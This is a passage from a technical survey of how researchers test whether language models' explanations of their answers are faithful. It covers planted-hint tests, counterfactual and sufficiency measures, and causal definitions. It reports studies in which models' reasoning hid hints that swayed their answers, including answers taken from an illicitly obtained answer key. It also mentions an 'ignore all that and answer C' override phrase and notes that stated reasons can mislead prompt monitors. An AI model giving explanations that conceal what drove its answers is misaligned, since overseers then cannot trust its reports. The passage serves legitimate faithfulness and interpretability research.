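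Doi and colleagues trained models to explain their answers by naming, redacting or replacing the most influential word that the search had found. On sentiment, this training raised the larger model's success rate from 30% to 60% with one-word replacements and from 14% to 26% with one-word lists. But the rate fell in a few combinations of model, task and kind of explanation. The rate for lists is low partly because some texts have no single necessary word for a model to name.

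### Factors that the explanation leaves out

An omission test starts from a factor the experimenter planted, rather than one the explanation cites, as in the flip test. The experimenter asks the model each question with and without a hint, keeps the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checks whether the explanation mentions the hint. If the model is deterministic, the hint was necessary for the answer in each of these cases, because the model answered differently without it.

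Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach for written reasoning in 2023. They built biases into prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging example questions so the answers followed a pattern. The biases influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. In another test, which Matton and colleagues later reused, Turpin's team added weak evidence to questions about social stereotypes. The models could then cite the evidence to justify a biased choice.

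Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a related experiment, training made models use hints more, but they mentioned using them in less than 2% of cases.

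Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. For example, the answer was supposedly favoured by a Stanford professor, chosen by the model itself in an earlier conversation, or taken from an answer key that somebody had accessed without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of about 36,000 runs with hints. They acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the unauthorised answer key 79% of the time, the professor 54% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer 36% of the time.

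The rates depend heavily on how one counts acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75% in Young's study, almost twice the figure from Chen's team. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Within Young's study, one classification method put acknowledgement of the professor at 54% and another at 97%. The first used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", and sent only the rest to a panel of models.

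The choice of which text counts as the explanation also matters. A rough keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning traces but only 29% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%, so a user who sees only that model's final answer would not learn about the hint.

A model's reasoning can also mention a factor without stating that it influenced the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, therefore checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. They gave 15 open-weight models questions about topics such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with information about the user's political or ethical views. The information appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search through the user's emails. It was either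 a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the user's views.

All 15 models stated the decision more often when the information was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, and more often when it was explicit. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Most earlier tests put the hint in the user's message, so they may overstate how often models mention hints that come from tools.

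The user's views may not have been necessary for every answer in this study. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the added information, so that information probably led the model to take a side. But only 43% to 58% of the answers followed the user's preference, depending on the condition, so some of those that did may have matched it by chance. One would also have to check whether the model switches sides when the user holds the opposite view.

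Requiring an explanation to mention a hint may be too strict in some cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to consider B first, and the model then finds a calculation that gives B and relies on it. An explanation that describes only the calculation is true but omits the hint, which was a necessary factor. An omission test does not check the reasons that the explanation states.

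*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for influences that nobody planted. A language model proposes factors that might affect a decision, and the system varies each one across many inputs. It then reports the factors that make a statistically significant difference but seldom appear in the tested model's reasoning. The search needs only black-box queries, but it can find only factors that the language model proposes.

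### Comparing effects with mentions

A model can pass an omission test by mentioning everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that repeats the whole input as its explanation, which would mention every factor that changed its answer along with all those that didn't. A better measure has to compare how often an explanation cites influential factors with how often it cites the rest.

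Matton and colleagues do this for concepts such as a patient's symptoms or a job candidate's age. They have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one of them changed or removed. They then collect 50 answers to each version and estimate how far the distribution of answers shifts. To make these estimates less noisy, they use a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size. They also calculate how often the explanations cite each concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' estimated effects and how often they are cited, so it is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects.

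The table below shows the results for the bake sale question. Each cell gives the size of the concept's effect, followed by the share of explanations that cited the concept.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 100% | 0.03, 100% | 0.03, 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 2% | 0.03, 0% | 0.03, 0% |
| The men's wealth | 0.28, 2% | 0.64, 0% | 0.03, 10% |
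| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which barely affected its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. GPT-3.5 also almost never mentioned wealth, but it got a good score because it cited the most influential concept, so a single score can hide such an omission.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The ranking is uncertain with so few questions. On social bias, the plausible range was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. Individual cases are clearer. In a question about a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but none of its explanations mentioned it. Nearly all of them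 cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which affected the answer much less.

The effects in this study are shifts in the whole distribution of answers, averaged over the alternatives where there are several, so they are not values of PN and don't need a noise coupling. But they share a limitation with PN, because the experimenters change one concept at a time. In the constructed example, where neither change has an effect alone, the faithfulness score would be undefined, since a correlation can't be calculated when one of the quantities never varies. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with correlated concepts and suggest changing several concepts together.

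Siegel and colleagues use a simpler edit and many more models. They insert a random adjective or adverb into a question, note whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation contains the new word. In one example, an older man sweeps the ground while somebody enters a building, and the task is to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. Inserting "greyish" before "building" changed its answer to "entailment", with a probability of 94%, but its explanation didn't contain the new word.

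One study tested 75 models from 13 families by inserting words into their inputs, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. One of its scores is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned that word. A model that repeats the whole input can't do well on this score, but the score also depends on how often the insertions change the answer. Suppose an explanation mentions 90% of the words that change the answer and 20% of those that don't. If the two groups are equally common, the correlation is 0.70. If only one word changes the answer for every hundred that don't, the correlation drops to 0.17, even though the model mentions each group at the same rate as before. Such imbalances are common, and on one dataset only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

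Siegel and colleagues therefore also compare the two rates of mention directly, while asking the model for explanations of different lengths. By all their measures, models that performed better on the tasks gave more faithful explanations, and within each family the larger models did better.

This agrees with the results of Kalyvas and colleagues but not with those of Matton and colleagues, whose oldest model had the highest scores. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size makes no consistent difference above a modest level of ability. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. Siegel and colleagues note that in commonsense questions the plausible explanation is probably also the true one, so a capable model can be faithful just by giving a plausible explanation. But when a social bias affects the answer, the plausible explanation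 is likely to be false.

### When the answer does not change

An explanation is false if it names a specific edit as one that would change a deterministic model's answer and the answer stays the same after that edit. The failed edits that Mayne and colleagues collected were false explanations in this sense, because each was given as a claim about what the model would have predicted.

The result is harder to interpret if the model's explanation was only "because of the hint" or listed the hint as important. It shows that the hint was not necessary compared with the alternative the experimenter chose, with everything else unchanged. A different alternative might have changed the answer, as a hint at C would have with the hint-first model. The edit may also have left the same information elsewhere in the prompt. If the model samples its answers, its explanation can vary between runs too, as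 Herrewijnen and colleagues point out.

Removing a factor that influenced the answer may leave the answer unchanged, even if the edit is perfect. If a review calls a film dull, predictable and badly acted, a model may draw on all three criticisms and still call the review negative when any one is missing. A low flip rate for lists of important words can therefore result from redundant evidence as well as false explanations. Redacting all the listed words together helps only if the list includes every criticism that would have been enough on its own.

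The experimenter could first remove the figures from the question and then delete the hint. The hint is now necessary, so deleting it changes the answer. This shows that the hint could produce B. But the content-first model passes the same test, even though it originally got B from the figures without using the hint.

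## Testing whether the stated reasons were sufficient

Deleting a hint cannot test a model's claim that the hint was enough to make it choose B. Researchers test such claims in three ways, all called sufficiency. Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS) considers cases that lack both the factor and the output, and is the probability that adding the factor would produce the output. Retention starts from the case to be explained, keeps the part of the input that the explanation cites, and removes or varies the rest. Rule sufficiency requires that, across a range of inputs, all or nearly all of those containing the cited part give the same output. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) instead calls an explanation sufficient if it justifies the correct answer, which an explanation can do without describing how the model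 reached that answer.

### Adding the factor where it was absent

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define PS as the probability that Y would have occurred if X had been x, given that X was x′ and Y did not occur:

PS = P(Yₓ = 1 | X = x′, Y = 0)

A policy maker might use the probability of sufficiency (PS) to judge how dangerous a chemical is to people who are still healthy. In this case, PS is the probability that a healthy person who was never exposed would have fallen ill if exposed. The probability of necessity (PN) concerns people who were exposed and did fall ill.

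In the auditor's log from the previous section, the content yields B in 70% of prompts. If a prompt had no hint and the model did not answer B, adding the hint would always produce B, so PS for the hint is 1, although PN is only 0.3. Pearl's third quantity, PNS, is the probability that the model would answer B with the hint and something else without it. This is true of the 30% of prompts whose content does not yield B, so PNS is 0.3.

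PS is fairly easy to estimate for a language model. The experimenter collects prompts without the hint to which the model gave an answer other than B, inserts the hint, and counts how often the model switches to B. Studies of planted hints incidentally make much the same measurement. In Young's study, models switched to the hinted answer in about 29% of runs. This is a rough estimate of PS for those hints, and probably a little low, because the total includes questions where the model had already chosen the hinted answer without the hint.

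But PS describes what the hint would do to other prompts. It doesn't apply to the prompt that the model is explaining, since that prompt already contains the hint and the model answered B.

### Keeping the cited part

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a retention test into a benchmark for text classifiers. ERASER consists of seven datasets, including film reviews, factual claims to verify and reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. Models have to answer and also select passages, called rationales, that support their answers. Their test is the sufficiency measure from the comparison by Shanklin and colleagues, the drop in the model's score when it sees only its rationale:

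SUFF = s(x) − s(x_R)

Here s(x) is the model's score for its original answer, usually a probability, given the whole input x, and x_R is the input cut down to the rationale R. A result of zero means the rationale alone gives the answer the same score as the whole input does. A negative result means the rest of the input lowered the score.

In the constructed example, the model still answers B if the experimenter deletes either the hint or the figures and keeps the other, so "because of the hint" and "because of the figures" both pass the sufficiency test.

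DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their measures were the best available. *ICE* (2026) points out that ERASER has no significance tests and no comparison with randomly chosen words, so a sufficiency score of 0.62 might be noise. In one of its examples, an explanation based on the model's attention weights picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". A gradient-based method picked words that did worse than random ones in every trial.

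Some researchers use Pearl's term "probability of sufficiency" (PS) for retention. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of data recorded over time, such as heart traces. It defines PS as the probability that the selected segments preserve the prediction when everything else is masked, given that masking those segments changes the prediction.

A classifier that detects heart attacks from electrocardiograms illustrates how sufficiency differs from necessity. A raised segment in some leads and a lowered one in others tend to occur together, and either one alone preserves the prediction. Masking the raised segment flips the prediction, but masking the lowered one does not. Something else in the trace must therefore count against a heart attack, because the lowered segment is enough by itself but not when everything except the raised segment is left in. A passage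 of text can likewise pass a retention test even though adding more of the original input would change the answer.

### Rules that hold across inputs

For a rule to be sufficient, the answer has to survive whatever accompanies the cited part. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) measures this with the probability

P(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S)

where f(x) is the model's answer to the original input, S is the set of cited features, and z is an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. The condition after the bar says that z has the same values as x for the cited features.

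The strictest version requires the same answer for every possible z. Logicians call a smallest set of features that achieves this a prime implicant. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* calls it a minimal sufficient reason. In the constructed example, the hint and the content are each such a set on their own.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) relaxes the requirement. An anchor is a rule, such as a list of words that must be present, for which the probability above reaches a chosen threshold. Among the rules that reach it, the algorithm looks for the one that applies to the most inputs. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw a weight for each feature or no explanation.

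With text, even the whole input may fail the strict test. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels "great" positive and "not great" negative. Nothing in "great" can guarantee a positive label, because "not great" contains all of it. The paper proves that a method can give sufficient explanations for every input only if no input contains another with a different label. Tables with a fixed set of columns always meet this condition, since no complete row can contain another, but texts, molecules and proteins often don't. In nine of the ten datasets it examined, some inputs contained others with different labels. In one dataset of molecules, 14% were part of a larger molecule with a different label.

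Hardly any passage in a prompt guarantees a particular answer whatever text is added to it, because someone can extend almost any prompt with "ignore all that and answer C". A claim that a language model's stated reasons were sufficient therefore has to specify which extensions it covers.

A variant of the constructed model shows how the three tests can give different results. Suppose the model answers B if the content yields B, and otherwise follows a hint unless the prompt tells it to ignore hints. The content yields B in 70% of prompts, and 25% of prompts contain the instruction to ignore hints. The content, the instruction and the presence of a hint are independent of one another. The prompt whose answer is being explained contains the hint and the figures but not the instruction.

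| Test | What the experimenter does | Result for the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's PS | Adds the hint to unhinted prompts that got another answer | B in 75% of cases |
| Retention | Keeps the hint from this prompt and deletes the figures | B every time |
| Rule sufficiency | Keeps the hint and varies the content and the instruction | B in 92.5% of cases |

The rule fails only when a prompt contains an instruction to ignore the hint and the prompt's content doesn't yield B, which happens in 7.5% of cases. It therefore holds in 92.5% of cases, which meets a threshold of 90% but not 95%. Retention gives the highest figure because deleting parts of this prompt never adds an instruction to ignore the hint.

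### Precision and recall

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, treat sufficiency and necessity as two conditional probabilities over the same set of inputs:

sufficiency = P(output | factor)

necessity = P(factor | output)

They compare these with the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts the output whenever the factor is present. Precision is the share of its positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. Their sufficiency is a form of rule sufficiency, and they show that an anchor's precision is a special case of it.

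Their definition of necessity is very different from Pearl's. In the original constructed example, suppose that half of the prompts contain the hint, and that the content alone would yield B in 70% of prompts, whether or not they contain the hint. The model then answers B on all of the hinted prompts and 70% of the others, so 59% of the B answers come from hinted prompts. If only a tenth of the prompts contained the hint, that figure would fall to 14%. Pearl's PN would be 0.3 in both situations, because it depends on what the model would have done without the hint, not on how common hints are.

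Watson and colleagues say Pearl's necessity measures whether a factor's absence is sufficient for the other outcome. Their own necessity measures how much of an outcome a factor accounts for, and they say Pearl has no equivalent. An auditor might use their measure to learn how many of a model's B answers could be due to hints.

Their procedure, called LENS, searches for small sufficient sets of features:

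1. Choose the range of inputs and draw a sample from it.
2. For each candidate set of features, calculate how often the inputs that match it get the output.
3. Go through the candidates in order of preference, for instance with smaller sets first, and keep each one that reaches a chosen threshold, unless it only adds to a set already kept.
4. Calculate the share of the cases with that output that at least one of the kept sets covers.

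LENS can return several explanations, whereas Anchors returns one. Watson and colleagues tried both on a film review classifier that correctly gave a negative label to the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched". Anchors listed six of the seven words. According to LENS, either "choose" or "even" alone was enough for the negative label. On 100 inputs from a credit dataset with a threshold of 90%, the explanations from Anchors fell short of the threshold 14% of the time, and those from LENS never did.

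LENS has to go through every combination of features, so it can't work on the individual words of a long text. Watson and colleagues suggest using larger units. For their spam filter, these included an email's sender, subject and first sentence.

### Factors that act through other factors

The conditional probabilities of Watson and colleagues describe causes only if the sample comes from interventions. In Beckers's bank example, every customer with a safety deposit box also gets a loan. Having a box would therefore score 100% for sufficiency in the bank's records, although renting one doesn't help a customer get a loan.

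Beckers distinguishes three kinds of causal sufficiency. In his example, a customer's income plus five times their savings must exceed 225,000, and their savings equal their initial deposit plus three tenths of their income.

Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient for the loan, because five times that sum exceeds the limit whatever the values of the other variables. An income of 50,000 with a deposit of 25,000 is only weakly sufficient. These give savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough as long as nobody changes the savings. But an applicant who hears that their income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings. The total would then drop to 150,000 and the bank would refuse the loan.

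Strong sufficiency lies between these two. The explanation names the factors that are enough and the variables that people must leave alone. Here the explanation would be "your income and deposit are enough, provided that you don't touch your savings". The safety deposit box isn't on the list, so the applicant can rent one or not. Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency.

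The distinction between weak and direct sufficiency matters for language models that write out their reasoning. A hint might be enough to make a model answer B because it leads the model to write an argument for B. The hint would be weakly sufficient, but not directly sufficient if the model answers C after somebody edits the argument. A reader told only that "the hint was enough" would not learn that editing the argument can change the answer.

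### The range of alternatives

Suppose now that the model answers B exactly when the prompt contains the hint and the content yields B, so that Y = H and K. To test whether the hint was sufficient, an experimenter keeps it and varies the content. The model then answers B only on the alternative prompts whose content yields B. If those make up 20% of the prompts in one test and 90% in another, a threshold of 80% makes the hint insufficient in the first test and sufficient in the second, even though the model and its explanation are the same in both.

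The reference distribution is the set of alternatives with their weights. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines sufficiency relative to this distribution. A set of features is sufficient if the model's average output stays close to the original output when those features are fixed and the others are drawn from the distribution.

The alternatives for a highlighted passage are inputs that contain the same passage, but they are less obvious for a free-text explanation. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, use other inputs that could have the same explanation. They prove that if those inputs don't all get the same output, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. The constructed example suggests why. When Y = H and K, some prompts that fit the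 explanation "because of the hint" get the answer B and others don't, so whether the explanation is sufficient depends on how much weight the distribution gives each group.

Their solution is to let the model supply the alternatives. The procedure, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it in their slides, has five steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It explains its answer.
3. It receives the explanation and writes other inputs that would fit it.
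4. It answers each of these new inputs.
5. The experimenters compare the new answers with the original one.

If the new answers match the original, the explanation is sufficient for the inputs it covers in the model's own judgment. Nguyen and colleagues call this self-consistent sufficiency. Testing for it doesn't require the experimenter to know in advance what the explanation might have left out, as a test with a planted hint does. Suppose a hint led the model to answer B, but its explanation is that the figures give B, when they actually give C. The new prompts will probably contain similar figures and no hint, so the model will answer C and the explanation will fail the test.

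The models' explanations were generally insufficient, although this test favours them by letting them choose the alternatives. Larger and more accurate models did only slightly better, if at all. The results agreed with those from planting changes in the input, where both tests could be used. The highest and lowest scores were predictable from the network's activations at the last token, so the network contains some information about whether its explanation will be sufficient.

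A low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is false. "I chose B because of the figures" may be true, but it doesn't give the figures, so the model might write new questions with different ones and get different answers. The test therefore penalises vague explanations as well as wrong ones. A false explanation can also get a high score. In the original constructed example, the hint-first model copies the hint, but if its explanation cites the figures and it writes new prompts with figures that give B, it will answer B every time.

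### One explanation, two scores

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested the same explanations for both necessity and sufficiency. They gave models two tasks, each with 100 invented cases. In the first, models recommended one of 13 financial advisers to a client, based on a profile with 18 fields such as age, goals and assets. In the second, they rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice.

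The models gave their decision and ranked the three factors that had influenced it most, choosing from a fixed list. Pawar and colleagues then calculated two scores for each factor, using three trials for each:

- the necessity score is the share of trials in which the decision changed when they changed or removed only that factor;
- the sufficiency score is the share of trials in which the decision stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed the other changeable information.

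The scores labelled PN and PS are flip and retention rates, not Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. Pearl's PS starts from cases where the factor and the output were both absent, while this sufficiency score starts from a case where both were present. Each trial is also a new run of the model with new random draws, whereas a counterfactual would reuse the draws from the original run.

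The study tested eight models: three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The table gives averages over all eight. The correlations measure how closely a model's ranking of its three factors matches their scores, with 1 being perfect agreement. A stronger factor left out means that a factor the model didn't cite scored higher than the weakest one it cited.

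| Measure | Adviser recommendation | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity scores | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation with sufficiency scores | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Stronger factor left out, by necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Stronger factor left out, by sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The risk task has lower omission rates partly because a prompt with three or four risky passages usually leaves at most one uncited, whereas a client profile leaves 15 fields uncited. The omission rates for advisers also compare the strongest of those 15 fields with the weakest of the three cited ones, which makes the explanations look worse than they were. When Pawar and colleagues compared the three cited fields with the three strongest uncited ones, the cited fields had higher average scores on both measures, though only slightly, so the models were far from choosing at random.

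Some of the disagreement comes from asking for a single ranking. The models were told to consider both whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it, and these criteria can give different orders. For the adviser task, the correlation between the necessity and sufficiency scores of the cited factors was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so no ranking could have matched both closely. Claude Sonnet 5's rankings agreed with necessity about equally well on the two tasks (0.571 and 0.573), but they agreed with sufficiency much less for advisers (0.273) than for risk (0.698).

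More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors but did not consistently help it rank them. As its reasoning effort rose from none to high, the share of adviser explanations that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% to 40%, and the share of risk-rating explanations that did so fell from 25% to 3%. The correlations between its rankings and the scores rose at first and then fluctuated.

The risks that the models cite most often could mislead a person who monitors prompts. When a jailbreak attempt was present, the models cited it more often than any other kind of risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the ratings more by both measures.

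### Unnatural inputs

To calculate the sufficiency scores for advisers, Pawar and colleagues replaced 17 of the 18 fields with "[UNKNOWN]". Such a client profile is very unusual, and the model's choice may reflect how it handles missing information. For that reason, they used a different valid value instead of this marker in their main necessity test.

The marker can favour one of the answers. Watson and colleagues tested a film review classifier that gave the standard token for an unknown word a positive label. If they had used that token to blank out words in a positive text, almost any explanation could have seemed sufficient. They used the word "plate" instead. They found that the classifier labelled "read book forget movie" positive because of "read", "forget" and "movie" together, and that replacing any one of the three made the label negative.

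*ICE* similarly argues that deleting words can produce text so unlike normal input that any prediction gets worse. The cited words then seem necessary because removing them damaged the text. In a retention test, the damage may make the model abandon its answer even though the cited words would have been enough in a normal sentence, or the model may keep its answer because that is its default for garbled text. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that evaluations of faithfulness rarely measure how sensitive the model is in general to small changes.

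Weinbauer and colleagues list several responses to this problem. One is to fill the gaps with plausible text and average the results over many fillings. This makes the inputs more natural, but somebody has to decide what is plausible, so the result again depends on the reference distribution. Another response is to train the model on incomplete inputs until they are no longer unusual for it. But training changes the model, so the result may not apply to the one that gave the explanation. *ICE* keeps the altered inputs and compares the cited words with random selections, which are damaged in similar ways.

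None of these replies helps with "great" and "not great", because both are natural inputs. Here the difficulty comes from the same word occurring in inputs with different labels. Weinbauer and colleagues also point out that a retention test based on deletion has the opposite weakness. An explanation can always pass it, if necessary by citing the whole input, and for some tasks the explanations that pass give no information about the classifier.

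### Predicting behaviour on nearby inputs

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which uses real data for its alternative cases. It tests 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on seven datasets about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. A model answers a question about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a similar case from the same dataset, which usually differs in one or two features. They predict once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.

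The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on which model gave the explanations. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

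This is close to a test of rule sufficiency. An explanation that gives the model's reasons implies that the model will decide the same way when those reasons apply again, and the predictors check whether it does. But explanations also score better on this test if they show when the model's answer will change.

The predictors might have improved simply because any sensible explanation reminds them of relevant facts. To check this, the researchers also gave them explanations from other models that had answered the question the same way. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were more capable. Its explanations therefore contain information specific to the model, so they are unlikely to be only plausible stories. The researchers attribute the advantage to self-knowledge, but it could also arise without introspection if a model tends to explain cases by the same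 features it uses to decide them.

Some explanations made the predictions worse. For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was therefore not sufficient for its choice, and the victims' gender, which is irrelevant to that principle, had made a difference.

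Using real data avoids strange inputs, but its features tend to vary together, so better predictions don't show that the cited factor was the cause. Changing one feature at a time would separate their effects but would also produce some unlikely patients.

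## Actual causation when several causes compete

When a prompt contains both the hint and the figures, each is sufficient for the answer B and neither is necessary, so tests of necessity and sufficiency can't show which one the model used. An explanation of which one it used is a claim about an actual cause, a factor that produced the output on this occasion.

### Two rock-throwers and one bottle

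The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw was not a but-for cause. Billy's throw wasn't one either, because the bottle would have shattered without it. Yet people readily say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

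This is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome and blocks a backup that would otherwise have produced it. If both rocks had hit the bottle together, each hard enough to break it, this would be overdetermination, in which two simultaneous causes are each sufficient. The but-for test finds no single cause in either case. Courts face the same problem. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2001) describes two fires advancing on a house. If one arrives first and burns the house down, many juries would treat it as the actual cause, even if the other would certainly have destroyed the house.

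In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested an early answer. A cause, in his account, is typically an INUS condition, which means an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Suppose a short circuit burned down a house. It couldn't have done so without flammable material nearby, and the material would not have caught fire without the short circuit. The two together were sufficient to burn the house down, but they were not necessary, because an overturned heater could also have done it.

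Mackie's condition works for overdetermination, because each rock belongs to its own sufficient condition. Preemption is harder to handle, because Billy's throw, together with his good aim and a bottle in the right place, was also enough to guarantee that the bottle would shatter. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, shows that causal models have the same problem if "sufficient" means only that the effect follows when we set the cause and leave everything else alone. Under that definition, Billy's throw counts as a cause.

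### Halpern's definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for test but applied it while holding some facts about the situation fixed. They published one version in 2001 and another in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then produced a simpler one, which recent work on neural networks mostly uses. Under this version, a set of variables X with the values x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given causal model and situation, if it meets three conditions:

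- AC1: X had the values x, and the outcome occurred.
- AC2: there are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values.
- AC3: no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The variables in W are the witness, though strictly Halpern's witness also includes their values and x′. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so any single variable that passes the but-for test is an actual cause. AC3 removes irrelevant additions to a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

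To get the right answer for the bottle, the model needs variables for whether each rock hits it. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. Holding that fact fixed and removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw isn't, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws, no matter which actual facts are held fixed.

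Suzy's case involves imagining a strange situation in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and nobody else throws, yet his rock doesn't hit. Halpern considers it because people who say Suzy broke the bottle point to the fact that her rock hit and Billy's didn't.

### Three circuits behind one table

In the constructed example, the model answers B if H (the hint) or K (content that yields B) is 1. Two more variables can describe how it reaches B: F is 1 if the model follows the hint, and G is 1 if it works the answer out. The model answers B if either F or G is 1, so Y = F or G. The table shows three ways to connect F and G to the inputs, and the values F and G take when H and K are both 1.

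| Circuit | Equation for F | Equation for G | Values when H = K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F = H | G = K | F = 1, G = 1 |
| 2 | F = H | G = K and not F | F = 1, G = 0 |
| 3 | F = H and not G | G = K | F = 0, G = 1 |

Circuit 2 is the hint-first model and circuit 3 is the content-first model. Circuit 1 follows the hint and does the calculation at the same time. All three circuits answer B unless H and K are both 0, so they have the same input-output table.

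In circuit 1, setting H to 0 makes F 0, but G is still 1 and the model still answers B. The answer remains B even if K, F or G is held at its actual value of 1, so H alone fails AC2, and so does K alone. Setting both H and K to 0 changes the answer. Among the inputs, only this pair is a cause, and H and K are each part of it. If F and G are also candidates, mixed pairs such as H and G also pass.

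In circuit 2, setting H to 0 makes F 0, which lets the calculation run, so G becomes 1 and the answer is still B. But AC2 allows us to hold G at its actual value of 0. With H and G both at 0, the model no longer answers B, so H is an actual cause, with G as the witness. K is not a cause, because F is 1 whatever value K takes. K isn't part of a larger cause either. Any set that changes the answer must include H or F, and each of those passes AC2 alone when G is held at 0, so AC3 rules out adding K.

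In Circuit 3, the roles of K and H are reversed. If K were set to 0, the model would fall back on the hint, but F was actually 0. Holding F at 0 while setting K to 0 changes the answer, so K is an actual cause and H is not.

If "because" refers to an actual cause, "I chose B because of the hint" is true of circuit 2 and false of circuit 3. For circuit 1, it gives only part of the cause. A complete explanation would be "The hint said B and I also worked out B, and either would have been enough."

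### The 2001 and 2005 versions

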